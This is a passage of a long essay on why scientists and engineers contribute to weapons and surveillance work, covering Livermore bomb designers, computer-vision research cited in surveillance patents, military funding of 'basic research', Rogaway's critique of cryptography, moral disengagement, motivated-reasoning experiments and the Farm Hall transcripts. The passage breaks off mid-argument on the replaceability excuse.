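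Until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, American weapons scientists organised their work around the tests. Designers competed to propose ways of getting a bigger explosion from less plutonium, or of making a weapon smaller or a different shape, and review committees approved only a few ideas. Gusterson told Caldicott in *Designed for death* that a designer whose idea made the test schedule would work feverishly for months, sometimes sleeping on a cot in the office. Weeks of 60 to 80 hours were common. An elite designer might spend 18 months preparing for an explosion that was over almost at once. The test showed whether the bomb had the predicted strength, and so whether the designer had understood the physics.

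Nuclear tests also determined a designer's standing among colleagues. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Gusterson writes that the laboratory tested people as much as weapons, and that designers served their apprenticeship and earned their rank through tests. So a designer who spent a year and a half on a warhead was working for the respect of the people best able to judge the work.

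Hugh DeWitt, a theoretical physicist at Livermore from 1957, gives a similar account in his 1989 article *At Peace With the Bomb*. He writes that designing a hundred-kiloton device that fits into a suitcase can be exciting and fun, and that designers give little thought to how anyone might use it. He says even staff who ran computer war games saw them as technical exercises. DeWitt had never designed a weapon and had become a public critic of the laboratory, so he may have judged his colleagues too harshly. But Gusterson, who came to like the scientists he talked to, also noticed that most of them mentioned what their bombs could do to people only in passing.

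DeWitt also lists practical attractions, including high pay, job security, travel and generous pensions. Secrecy also made it harder to leave, because designers might not be able to show another employer what they had done. Gusterson said they had "mortgaged their careers" to national defence. Those who stayed for decades may have done so because the work fascinated them or because they had nowhere else to go.

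### Many politics, one laboratory

Gusterson found people with varied political views at Livermore, which suggests that no single conviction had brought them there. They included committed anti-communists and more liberals than he expected, some of whom had marched for civil rights or against the Vietnam War. Three quarters of the weapons scientists were active Christians, and some of them suffered when local churches attacked the laboratory in the 1980s. Gusterson thought Los Alamos was rather more Republican.

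This variety is evidence against any single motive. It rules out the idea that designing bombs attracts only hawks, and it weakens the idea that the designers had no values, since many of them had made some sacrifice for theirs. They did largely agree that their weapons deterred war. But that belief may have brought them to the laboratory, or they may have picked it up after arriving, and interviews with people who already work there can't easily show which.

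The liberals, the churchgoers and the anti-communists had their daily work in common. It could give them a reason to cooperate without settling their disagreements, which may be why Gusterson called their passion for invention "a source of binding energy".

### How the work takes over

These accounts suggest how someone can start building something for a reason and continue without thinking about that reason. This starts with a problem hard enough to fill a person's attention. A designer who works 80 hours a week has little time left to reconsider the project, and probably spends some of that time thinking about the design.

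The person must also be able to find out whether an answer is right. Feynman could check a calculation in weeks or less. The Livermore designers often waited much longer, but they eventually learned whether the bomb matched their prediction. No experiment will settle whether anyone ought to build the bomb. A physicist may spend an afternoon on that moral question and make no progress, when the same time spent on physics would often have produced something to show a colleague.

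Admired colleagues strengthen the pull. They offer rivalry and praise, and leaving the work means leaving them. Their presence is also reassuring. A young physicist at Los Alamos who wondered whether the project was wrong could see Bethe, Bohr and Fermi working on it and reasonably suppose that they had thought the question through, although Bethe's testimony suggests that he hadn't.

People absorbed in a technical problem put off the moral question until the technology works, which seems sensible because many projects fail and the question may never arise. But builders have the most influence before the technology works, while the project still needs them. The Los Alamos scientists who had planned to join the debate after the first test had only about three weeks before Hiroshima, and the government, which now had a working bomb, needed them less.

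Postponing the question isn't always wrong, because learning that a weapon is feasible can change what is sensible to do about it, as Oppenheimer's testimony showed. Rotblat also postponed deciding whether to leave, but he had made his work depend on whether Germany might build a bomb, which he could check. People who postpone the question until "later", without saying what would make them return to it, can keep postponing it.

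The evidence comes mostly from memories and interviews, and none of these accounts measured whether people thought less about ethics once they were absorbed in a problem. Two events come closer to a test. When Germany dropped out of the race to build a bomb, the original reason for the project disappeared but the physics stayed the same, and almost everyone stayed. This shows that fear of Germany wasn't needed to keep them there, though the war with Japan had given many of them another reason. Livermore's scientists instead lost part of their technical work when nuclear testing stopped in 1992. They talked of having been thrown away, and one put a sign on his door saying he would work for food. Some of their anxiety lifted when the government agreed to buy expensive equipment for simulating explosions. They may have needed a new problem, but the same deal also saved their jobs.

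Gusterson's own experience suggests that people may not need to work on the physics to become comfortable with nuclear weapons. He had bad dreams about nuclear war when he arrived at Livermore, and after years among the designers he no longer had them. He didn't work on bombs or tests himself, so living with people who were at ease with the weapons seems to have been enough to make him more comfortable with them too.

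### What biologists gave up to do research

People who care a lot about the research itself should accept less money to do more of it. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) tested this by comparing the job offers that each biologist received when finishing postdoctoral training. He asked whether employers who let scientists publish their findings and choose their own projects could pay them less.

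Comparing different people's salaries can hide how much pay scientists give up to publish. Suppose a very good biologist has an offer of $75,000 from a firm that allows publishing and one of $100,000 from a firm that doesn't. A weaker biologist has offers of $45,000 and $60,000 from the same two firms. Each would give up 25% to publish. If the first takes the job with publishing and the second takes the job without, a survey will show $75,000 against $60,000, and publishing will seem to come with higher pay.

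Stern avoided this by comparing only offers made to the same person. His sample had 66 biologists with 166 offers, although missing answers cut the main salary analysis to 123 offers. When he ignored who had received which offer, permission to publish made almost no difference to pay. When he compared each biologist's offers with one another, employers that allowed publishing paid about 25% less, or roughly $15,000 a year based on the average offer of a little over $60,000.

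Stern also asked them to rank their offers. Of the 53 who did, only 16 (30%) said their best-paid offer also gave them the most freedom to choose projects.

The 25% figure is less certain than it looks, because more than nine in ten offers allowed publishing and the estimate depends on the dozen or so that didn't. The discount also shrank, and became only marginally significant, when Stern left out university jobs. In the abstract of the later journal version, also called *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, he still reports a negative link between pay and research freedom but gives no percentage. But the discount may understate how much scientists value publishing. A firm that lets its staff publish may hear about new discoveries sooner, become more productive and share some of the gain with them as higher pay, which would hide part of the pay they give up to publish.

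Wanting to publish also differs from being absorbed in a problem, because publishing brings recognition and can help a career. Stern still found that biologists accepted lower pay to publish after he allowed for their promotion prospects. The Livermore designers often could not publish. If they valued publishing as much as the biologists did, the laboratory had to offer something else instead, such as freedom, good pay or the chance to work on the bombs. Advanced equipment may not have been enough, since Stern found no sign that biologists accepted lower pay to work with the most advanced machines.

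Stern's result supports the general idea that many scientists will accept lower pay to do the kind of work they want. That weakens the filter Nyborg described, because someone who accepts low pay at an admired organisation may be there for the research rather than the cause.

### Hinton and Oppenheimer's remark

When people asked Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, why he worked on a technology that could be dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it (The Week, *Geoffrey Hinton*). He had stopped saying this by May 2023, when he left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. In an interview, he said that part of him regretted his life's work, and Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with the thought that "somebody else would have" done it.

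Hinton's old answer is unusual among stated motives because it claims no benefit for anyone. Listeners may be inclined to believe it for that reason, since someone inventing an excuse could easily find a nobler one. But it is also an easy answer to give, because curiosity is a failing scientists don't much mind admitting to, and quoting Oppenheimer associates the speaker with an eminent physicist. Hinton later stopped giving this answer, which doesn't show that it was false. He may have been as curious as he said and later decided that curiosity wasn't a good enough reason.

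Hinton's paraphrase also left out the end of Oppenheimer's sentence, where he said that people argue about what to do with a technology only after they have made it work. Hinton was 75 when he left Google to have that argument, and millions of people were already using tools built on his ideas.

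## How general research and divided work hide the eventual use

Even the physicists who stopped thinking about the bomb knew they were building one. Many people who contribute to surveillance or weapons know less about how their work will be used. A doctoral student may spend three years on software that separates moving shapes from a still background, and a security firm may later use it to follow people through a railway station. Her daily work involves pixels and error rates, and nobody has deceived her, because the software had no single purpose when she wrote it. In other cases the purpose is already settled, but the employer divides the work so finely, or says so little about the customer, that few of the people doing it understand the whole project.

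### From conference papers to patents

Research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets pictures and video, is unusually easy to trace to products, because researchers publish their methods and inventors cite the papers in their patents. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's most influential conference, covering 1990 to 2020, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. A later version appeared in *Nature*, and Nature Asia's press release for it, *コンピューターサイエンス:コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), gives the same totals.

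Six researchers read 100 of the papers, all from 2010 or later, and 100 patents that cited them. They read every line and figure and recorded the most specific kind of human data that each document dealt with. Half of the documents had more than one reader, and those readers decided together what to record.

| What the technology analyses | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
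| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal traces, such as preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "objects", "images" and the like | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human things | 1% | 1% |

90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people or the places they use. Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance more broadly than most people do, as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. Software that detects pedestrians for a driverless car, for example, falls into the second row. They argue that the possibility of being monitored can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves. The 90% is better read as a measure of how much of this research is about seeing people than of how much is about tools like police cameras.

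For the full collection, the researchers used a computer search that counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of nearly sixty words and phrases. Of the 1990s papers cited by any patent, half were cited by at least one surveillance patent. For the 2010s, the share was 79%. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose from about 330 to about 1,840, while the number cited only by other kinds of patent rose from about 330 to 490.

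The list includes "surveillance", "prison" and "license plate", but also "hand", "office", "man", "street" and "recommend". The researchers checked each word against ten patents and dropped unreliable ones such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. One word is still weak evidence of what an invention is for, and the more patents cite a paper, the more likely it is to be counted. The trend is probably real, since the papers' titles also changed, from words like "edge" and "surfaces" in the 1990s to "person" and "action" in the 2010s. The exact percentages deserve less trust than those from the documents that people read.

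The search found that in 69% of the field's specialities, surveillance patents cited most of the papers that any patent cited. These specialities included background subtraction, the task of the student with the moving shapes. A researcher who avoided face recognition on principle could have chosen background subtraction instead and still had their work cited in surveillance patents.

### People as "objects"

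Computer-vision researchers use the term "object detection" for finding and labelling things in a picture, and the "objects" are often people. In one paper Kalluri and colleagues read, the researchers said they would "simply use the term objects" for human body parts as well as for things. Another paper, on classifying objects, never mentioned humans in its text, but the categories in its first figure, in tiny print, included "person", "people" and "person sitting". A third, on picking out the important regions of an image, had test pictures of people walking along a pavement.

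Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, said in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this wording makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. She seems right about the effect, since a student can learn the method from such papers, improve it and publish the improvement without writing the word "person".

It is unclear whether researchers chose the word to hide the eventual use. Software may outline a car and a cyclist by the same procedure, and a writer who needs one term for both will naturally choose a general one. Kalluri and colleagues call the language obfuscating, but one would expect the same wording from people who were thinking only about the procedure.

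### Dividing the job

Before a published method is used in a street camera, other people collect and label pictures, then build, sell and install a product. Each of them can describe their own part accurately and leave out the rest.

In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the field's three main conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found public evidence of military work for 29% and of surveillance work for another 15%. Among sponsors that collect and label data, about 79% had such ties, mainly through contracts with defence and law enforcement agencies. Labelling is far removed from the finished weapon, and someone who draws boxes around vehicles in photographs does the same task whether the customer makes delivery vans or drones.

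These figures describe firms, not the people in them or the projects they worked on. A conglomerate with one military product counts the same as an arms maker, and one researcher did most of the classifying. Some categories may also contain very few sponsors. But one case in the study shows in more detail how the same task can serve both a good purpose and a troubling one.

In 2020 one of the conferences hosted a workshop on fair face recognition, whose organisers hoped to advance the field "for the good of society". Face-recognition software tends to make more mistakes with people who aren't white, and a linked competition asked entrants to reduce errors related to gender and skin colour. It drew 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions. AnyVision, an Israeli face-recognition company, funded the prizes of €1,000 and €500 and helped label the pictures. According to Garcia and Katirai,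 Israeli authorities are among the company's main clients, and its systems operate across the Occupied Palestinian Territory.

A system that confuses darker faces is unjust to the people it misidentifies, and it also works poorly for a customer who wants to track them. An entrant could therefore work sincerely for equality and solve the sponsor's problem with the same code. Garcia and Katirai don't show that any entry ended up in an AnyVision product, and they acknowledge that sponsorship can't prove such a link. Most authors know less about who will use their work than these entrants, who knew the sponsor's name.

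### "Basic research" for the battlefield

Academics who hesitate to take military money often distinguish applied research from basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular use in mind. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue that this distinction gives less moral protection than it seems to. They gathered 7,187 documents in which the US Department of Defense invited grant applications between 2007 and 2023, searched them by computer, and read a selection closely.

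For its 2024 Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, the US Department of Defense invited "blue sky" research and defined basic research as work "without specific applications" in mind. It also required the work to be "related to long-term national security needs", and listed training students for the defence workforce as one aim. In a programme for historically Black colleges, the Army Research Office asked for work on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and said it could help with "field artillery targeting". Another basic-research call was for an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

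Other calls named the use from the start. In 2010 DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, wanted a camera for unmanned ground vehicles that could recognise actions and send alerts about them. Its examples included a vehicle approaching a checkpoint and a person leaving a building. One diagram showed a boy carrying a box towards a soldier, and the system was supposed to predict that he would hand it over. Researchers could present the same work at a conference as action recognition, without mentioning the military use.

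Widder and colleagues conclude that the label "basic research" shields academics from moral questions while enlisting them in preparing for war. They chose their examples to illustrate the argument, so the examples don't show how common such language is. A call for proposals also shows only what a sponsor hoped to get, and professors may promise relevance to the battlefield and then do the research they already wanted to do. Academics influenced officials too, who took up academic fashions soon after they appeared, asking for deep learning in 2017 and for a newer technique in 2024. The three researchers therefore describe the enlistment as mutual, and say they aim less to attribute intent than to trace how the two sides' interests meet. Gururaja notes that military funding partly supports his own work, though not this study.

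The calls do show what an applicant could have known. The lidar call mentioned artillery targeting, and a professor who answered it had that text available when she wrote her proposal. Her doctoral student, who is paid from the grant, may never have seen the call.

Universities make a similar distinction between weapons research and other military work. Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department. Widder and colleagues report that it classified an autonomous tactical vehicle named Crusher as non-weapons research because the university itself had built no weapons onto it. An engineer on that project could truthfully say she didn't make weapons, even if someone else was going to attach them to the vehicle.

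### What employers keep back

Feynman's card-punching soldiers weren't told what their work was for during a war, but technology companies have also kept quiet about military work in peacetime. Garcia and Katirai point to internal Google emails, leaked in 2018, about efforts to conceal the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to detect objects in drone footage automatically. They also found that about 30% of the conference sponsors with military or surveillance ties did not advertise those ties. They identified them through news reports, funding records and outside databases, so an applicant who read only the company's website would not have known about them.

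When Google's workers learned of Maven, many campaigned against it. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) report in *The implicated scientist* that the workers pressed the company not to renew the contract and slowed its move towards military work. The protest is some evidence that secrecy had mattered, because people who were willing to work for Google but not on Maven had no reason to object until they knew about the contract. Such secrecy may now be less common, since Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia also report that leading technology companies have begun to announce their military partnerships.

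An organisation can also reveal a purpose in stages. Rotblat was already at Los Alamos when he heard Groves's remark about the Soviets. Research grants can work in a similar but milder way. In the "Internet of Battlefield Things" programme, the core project counted as basic research, and teams could then seek more money for applied work under what the sponsor called an "Enhanced Program". By the time a team considers that step, it may have hired people and promised students several years of support. Someone who would have refused the whole job at the start may accept it in stages, because each stage adds little to what she has already agreed to and refusing has become harder.

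Dividing a project into stages can also work against the sponsor, because it gives people a place to stop. A team could finish the core project and decline the rest.

### Which puzzles cryptographers choose

A researcher can also have political effects by leaving some problems unstudied. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the scale of American electronic surveillance. Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, thought his field had failed, because its basic purpose is to let people communicate securely. He found that most of his colleagues didn't think the news had anything to do with them. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), he writes that they saw cryptography as a "fun, deep, and politically neutral game".

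His argument against them applies whatever they intended. Politics is about who has power, and cryptography determines who can read information and what they can do with it. Choosing which cryptographic problems to solve therefore affects who has power, even if the person choosing wants only an elegant proof.

One of Rogaway's examples is identity-based encryption. In ordinary public-key encryption, Bob makes two keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Alice has to find his public key before she can send him an encrypted message. In identity-based encryption, Bob's email address serves as his public key, but a central authority has to issue his secret key. Whoever controls that authority can read everyone's messages, so an intelligence agency would need to subpoena or break into only one place. Researchers call the authority the "private key generator", a name that Rogaway says sounds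 more like an algorithm than an institution. He thinks the idea leans towards central control but isn't beyond repair, since designers can split the authority's secret among several parties.

As evidence that cryptography neglected privacy, Rogaway compares the influence of two papers from the early 1980s. David Chaum's paper proposed a way to hide who was emailing whom, and Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's gave encryption a rigorous mathematical footing. Researchers cited the two about equally often, but the ten most influential papers citing Chaum shared no conference or journal with the ten most influential citing Goldwasser and Micali. Cryptographers built their discipline on Goldwasser and Micali's paper and left Chaum's problem largely to others. Rogaway points out that cryptographers did define Chaum's problem rigorously some twenty years later, and had welcomed harder problems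 in the meantime, which counts against the obvious explanation that it didn't suit mathematicians.

Rogaway suspects that funding had something to do with it. He checked by hand the papers at a leading cryptography conference that acknowledged outside American funding. Fewer than 15% of them named the Defense Department in 2000–2010, compared with 65% in 2012–2015. The neglect of Chaum's problem began well before that increase, so military money can't be the whole cause. The NSA was content with the field in any case. One of its employees reported from a 1992 conference not seeing "how things could have been better for our purposes".

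*On Phillip Rogaway's The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, raises the possibility that cryptographers did good work but the people who secure actual computers let the public down, or that nobody put the research to use. The blogger still tends to side with Rogaway, who holds that better uptake would help only if the field had been working on the right problems. Neither suggests that many cryptographers wanted to help the NSA, but on Rogaway's account they helped it by being interested in something else.

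### What researchers can fairly say in reply

A researcher whose paper underlies a surveillance patent can reasonably defend herself by pointing out that general methods have many uses. Nature Asia lists driverless cars, robotics, protein design and climate modelling among the applications of computer vision, and people working in those fields need object detection as much as any police force does.

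Judging research by its sponsor can also mislead. Garcia and Katirai describe NATO-funded researchers who used drones to film honeybees trained to gather where they smell explosives, so that software could locate buried landmines. Mines killed or injured 6,279 people in 2024, and nine in ten were civilians. An army could use the same method to clear a path for an attack, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that this was the researchers' aim.

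Authors also cannot predict very far ahead how their work will be used. A patent typically follows a paper by three or four years, and someone else usually writes the patent. Rogaway, who wants scientists to take far more responsibility for their work, concedes that it "can be impossible to foresee" whether a line of research will do good or harm.

A patent reveals little about the motive behind a paper it cites. Suppose one researcher wants to stop cars from hitting pedestrians and another wants to help the police follow demonstrators. Either could publish the same pedestrian detector, and the same patents would cite it.

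This is a full defence for someone who published on edges and surfaces in the 1990s, and a good one for most work on general tasks such as background subtraction. It applies to most of what the keyword search counted, because the search looked for words in the patents, not in the papers. Kalluri and colleagues answer that they studied uses the documents report, so nobody can attribute their findings to unforeseen misuse. That is fair for some of the papers they read. In one, the researchers listed "people monitoring in public areas" and identity checks among the applications, so they had foreseen the use. The answer is weaker for a paper only about detecting people, since the researchers may have had cars in mind.

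The defence of not being able to foresee the use also fails for the professor who applied for funding under a call that mentioned artillery, and for an engineer at a company whose only customers are police forces. It weakens over time for everyone else. Nobody can predict which patents will cite a new face-recognition paper, but by 2024 about 83% of the conference sponsors that specialised in face recognition had surveillance business. A newcomer to the field can reasonably guess what kind of agency will use her method, even if she can't say which one.

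The motives of the entrants in the fairness competition are harder to judge, because their entries don't show whether they looked into the sponsor. They could have learned a lot from a few minutes' search. Some may have looked and decided that fairer software was worth having anyway, some may have preferred not to look, and some, perhaps most, may never have thought of it.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who are AI researchers themselves, try to discuss responsibility without settling questions like that. They borrow the term "implicated subject" from the scholar Michael Rothberg, who uses it for someone who contributes to or benefits from a harmful system without starting or controlling it. They apply it to AI researchers, whose field supplies methods for weapons and who receive grants, high salaries, travel and status in return. They say explicitly that they aren't assigning blame or guilt.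 They want researchers to acknowledge the connection and then do what their position allows. For example, a tenured professor risks less by turning down a sponsor than an international student does by joining a sit-in.

This avoids the problem of motive, but by their own account most people are implicated in some injustice, so the term can't distinguish a researcher who took every reasonable care from one who took none. It is more useful for asking what someone does after learning how the work is used. Rogaway himself had joined an unsuccessful application for Defense Department money a few years before he wrote his essay. He wrote that he wouldn't do it again, and that it had taken him a long time to see that the funding researchers accept affects what they believe.

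## How people come to believe their own justifications

Rogaway wrote that funding affects what researchers believe, without accusing anyone of lying. A cryptographer who takes military money and later decides that it does no harm may be giving her honest opinion, and she may be right. An outsider who looks only for lies will miss any effect the money had on that opinion.

### Learning which reasons to give

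In *Situated actions and vocabularies of motive* (1940), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills treats motives as things that people claim for themselves and attribute to one another. This differs from the ordinary view that a motive is something inside a person, which her words express. Mills argues that each kind of social situation has its own stock of motives. People learn which reasons those around them will accept, and they give those reasons.

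A recruit to the Livermore weapons laboratory would have heard colleagues explain many times that their bombs deterred war. When a relative asked about her job, she could have given the same explanation, and nobody at work would have questioned it. She could also have said that she loved the physics, which her colleagues might have welcomed more than people at her church. Both answers could be true. But after talking about deterrence for ten years, she might have found it hard to say whether she had believed in it before she arrived.

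*Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991) criticizes later sociologists for using Mills to justify studying only how people talk about motives, and neglecting what an action means to the person doing it. The same mistake is easy to make with AI researchers, many of whom say they want the technology to go well for humanity. Because that is a conventional thing to say in their field, they might say it even if it didn't motivate them, but it could still be their real reason.

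### Keeping one's standards and doing the work

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the way people with ordinary moral standards do harm without feeling bad about it. *Mechanisms of moral disengagement in the exercise of moral agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) argues that people restrain themselves partly by condemning their own bad conduct, but that this self-condemnation works only when something activates it. Someone can therefore keep the same standards and behave very differently from one situation to the next. The paper identifies four points at which moral disengagement can happen.

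A person can redescribe what she is doing by citing a worthy purpose, comparing it with something worse or giving it a milder name. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement* gives the example of calling innocent citizens "collateral damage". Computer-vision researchers who call pedestrians "objects" may find similar comfort in the word, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. She can also obscure her own part in the harm, which is easy for someone who only labels pictures. She can ignore the consequences, for instance by never looking up the project's sponsor. Or she can blame the people harmed, and decide that anyone the police are following probably deserves it.

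Critics of contested work can misuse this list, because it is based on the assumption that the conduct is harmful. A Livermore designer who said that nuclear weapons prevent wars was citing a worthy purpose, and if the weapons did prevent a war, she was right. Bandura's account explains how someone could be comfortable with a bad justification, but critics still have to show that it is bad.

### One case file, two readings

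People engage in motivated reasoning when they reach the conclusion they want through thinking that feels impartial to them. This is hard to demonstrate outside a laboratory because people with different interests usually have different information too. In the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues got around this problem with a study based on a lawsuit.

In one experiment, pairs of students bargained over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver after a collision. The experimenters randomly made one student in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew that the other had the same pages. A judge had also read them and awarded $30,560, but the students didn't know the amount. Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and said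 what settlement would be fair.

They then had half an hour to agree. Every five minutes both made a sealed offer, and if the offers didn't overlap, each side lost $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied. The sums were imaginary, but the students earned small amounts of real money based on them. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor 2006) describes the 1995 version step by step. Every $10,000 in the case was worth a dollar to the students, and a guess within $5,000 of the judge's award earned another dollar.

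A plaintiff had no reason to exaggerate her guess, because the other side would not see it and she was paid for accuracy. Yet in the early experiments, plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice those of defendants.

In the 1995 experiment, some students learned their role before reading the file, while others learned it only after reading the file and making their guesses. Those who knew their role from the start disagreed more about the case and settled less often. They seem to have read the file as plaintiffs or defendants, giving more weight to the testimony that helped them. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias comes from this selective evaluation of information.

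Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff then looked for a remedy in *Creating Convergence* (1997). They ran the same case with 98 business students and had roughly half of the pairs write down the weaknesses in their own side's position before making their guesses.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
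| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The remaining gap of $4,676 is small enough to be due to chance. The economists had earlier tried just telling students about the bias, but it made no difference. Those students expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

A later replication leaves the size of the effect in doubt. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their role first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and one statistical analysis favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, partly because the way students weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the difference.

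Attempts to correct this bias may not work everywhere. Spamann (2024) found that law students acting as advocates leaned towards their own side after 40 minutes or less with a case, and a simple intervention didn't remove the bias. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2014) describe an experiment in which people investigated a cheating case for either a university or the accused student. Participants were told to be fair and objective, but their roles still biased them.

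Practising lawyers also make predictions that favour their clients. But as Spamann points out, lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so some may have believed in the case before they took it. The same is true of AI developers. If an engineer at an AI company thinks the risks are manageable, her job may have shaped that opinion, or she may have taken the job because she already held it. The experiments show that a role alone can bias honest judgement within an hour, but not how much a career and a large block of shares would bias it.

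### Ten physicists hear about Hiroshima

In the summer of 1945 the Allies were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house. Most of them had worked on Germany's uranium project. According to the archive GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, the project's researchers had told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in June 1942 that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had. Germany gave up on a bomb, and the physicists concentrated on a nuclear reactor, which they called an engine.

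The British secretly recorded their guests' conversations. Europhysics News (2007) reports that they translated the recordings on the spot and sent them to a few senior British and American officials. They transcribed only what seemed useful to intelligence, but the transcripts still show ten people trying to explain their conduct within hours of learning that they needed to.

Shortly before dinner on 6 August, a British officer told Otto Hahn that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb. Hahn, who had helped discover nuclear fission, said he felt personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths. He needed several drinks before he could go down and tell the others. Werner Heisenberg, the project's most eminent physicist, refused to believe it and suggested that some American dilettante was bluffing.

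The BBC confirmed the news at nine o'clock, and the first explanations for Germany's failure to build a bomb were practical. Paul Harteck said that Germany could never have spared 56,000 workers. Then Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's protégé, said he believed the physicists hadn't built a bomb because they "didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn replied that he didn't believe that, but was thankful they had failed.

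Weizsäcker himself gave more than one account. The same evening he said that they had all been convinced nobody could finish a bomb during the war, but also that with an earlier start they might have had one by the winter of 1944–45. After midnight Erich Bagge, a younger physicist, told him that everyone at a meeting in Berlin in September 1939 had said the work must be done. Weizsäcker answered that half of them had been against it. Bagge later told another colleague that it was absurd for Weizsäcker to say he hadn't wanted the project to succeed. "That may be so in his case," he added, "but not for all of us."

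The next morning, Weizsäcker told Max von Laue that history would record that Germany under Hitler had developed the engine peacefully, while the Americans and the English developed "this ghastly weapon of war".

The physicists knew that different listeners would want different reasons, much as Mills described. Walther Gerlach, who had administered the project at the end of the war, sobbed in his room and feared that Germans would accuse them of having sabotaged everything, so at home they might have to show that they had done their best. In England they might have to show that they hadn't, and Gerlach warned his colleagues not to say in front of the Englishmen in the house that they should have tried harder.

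### Whether they made up the story afterwards

Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics*, argue that the German physicists constructed the flattering account after Hiroshima. They rely on von Laue, who was at Farm Hall but had done no fission research, so he had less to explain away. In a 1959 letter, he recalled that the group developed a "version" at mealtimes in which they had not really wanted the bomb. He wrote that Weizsäcker led these discussions, that Heisenberg was mostly silent, and that he heard nobody mention an ethical point of view.

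The physicists' early conduct is also evidence against the story. The New York Review of Books reports that by the end of April 1939 Harteck and others were alerting the German army to a possible uranium explosive. In 1940 Weizsäcker suggested to the army's weapons bureau that neptunium, which a reactor would produce, could fuel a weapon. Bernstein and Cassidy ask why he would have handed over the idea if he objected on principle.

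Bernstein and Cassidy's most technical argument concerns how much uranium-235 a bomb needs. Heisenberg told Hahn that night that he had never worked it out, because he never believed anyone could produce pure uranium-235. He then improvised an estimate of about a ton. They find that his own assumptions give 13 tons, more than any bomber of the time could carry, and that his method was also wrong. He didn't outline a proper calculation until a week later. They argue that the Germans can't have kept a bomb from Hitler if they had never solved the hard problems of making one. In their view, the physicists had convinced themselves that a bomb wasn't feasible in wartime.

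Others have defended the physicists' version, most notably Robert Jungk in a 1956 book and Thomas Powers in a book from 1993. Some have argued that Heisenberg understood more than he admitted, even to Hahn. Bernstein and Cassidy call this absurd, and Heisenberg would have had to keep pretending to a friend when he thought nobody else was listening.

The idea that the physicists were reluctant has more support. Before the BBC had confirmed the news, Karl Wirtz said he was glad they hadn't had the bomb, and later that evening Heisenberg said that "at the bottom of my heart" he had been glad to be working on an engine. These remarks came too early to be explained by the mealtime discussions von Laue described. The missing calculation also fits either view, since a physicist might not bother with it because he thinks a bomb is out of reach or because he doesn't much want one.

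Some of the German physicists probably were relieved that a bomb was out of reach, but the later version presented that relief as a refusal to build one. Weizsäcker was not necessarily lying, and even Bagge allowed that Weizsäcker might have been telling the truth about himself. The recordings can't settle this, because they capture only the motives the men stated to each other in private.

Weiss, in *Scientific blinders*, thinks that technical zeal blinded the physicists to ethical questions, which seem to have come up for the first time that evening. When Gerlach asked what they had been working for, Hahn listed technical aims such as building an engine and calculating the weight of atoms. But if Bagge remembered the 1939 meeting correctly, at least some of them had heard the moral question raised at the very start. He recalled that someone there called it an open question whether one ought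 to do such a thing, and that the physicist Walther Bothe then stood up and said it must be done.

### "The normal excuse"

Gerlach could also console himself that nobody could have prevented the bomb's development. This is close to the replaceability argument that someone else would do the job anyway. Geoffrey Hinton used that argument about his own work in 2023, but called it "the normal excuse", according to Fortune. He seems not to have trusted it completely. One commenter on *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied that Hinton is among the few people who can't use it.

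Bandura would recognise the argument as a way of obscuring one's own part in a harm. But it is also a prediction about what would happen if the person refused, and the prediction can be correct. Suppose that harm h results if an engineer takes a job and harm s if a substitute does, and that p is the probability that a substitute turns up. If nobody does the job, there is no harm. Taking it then does less expected harm than refusing if

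h < p × s

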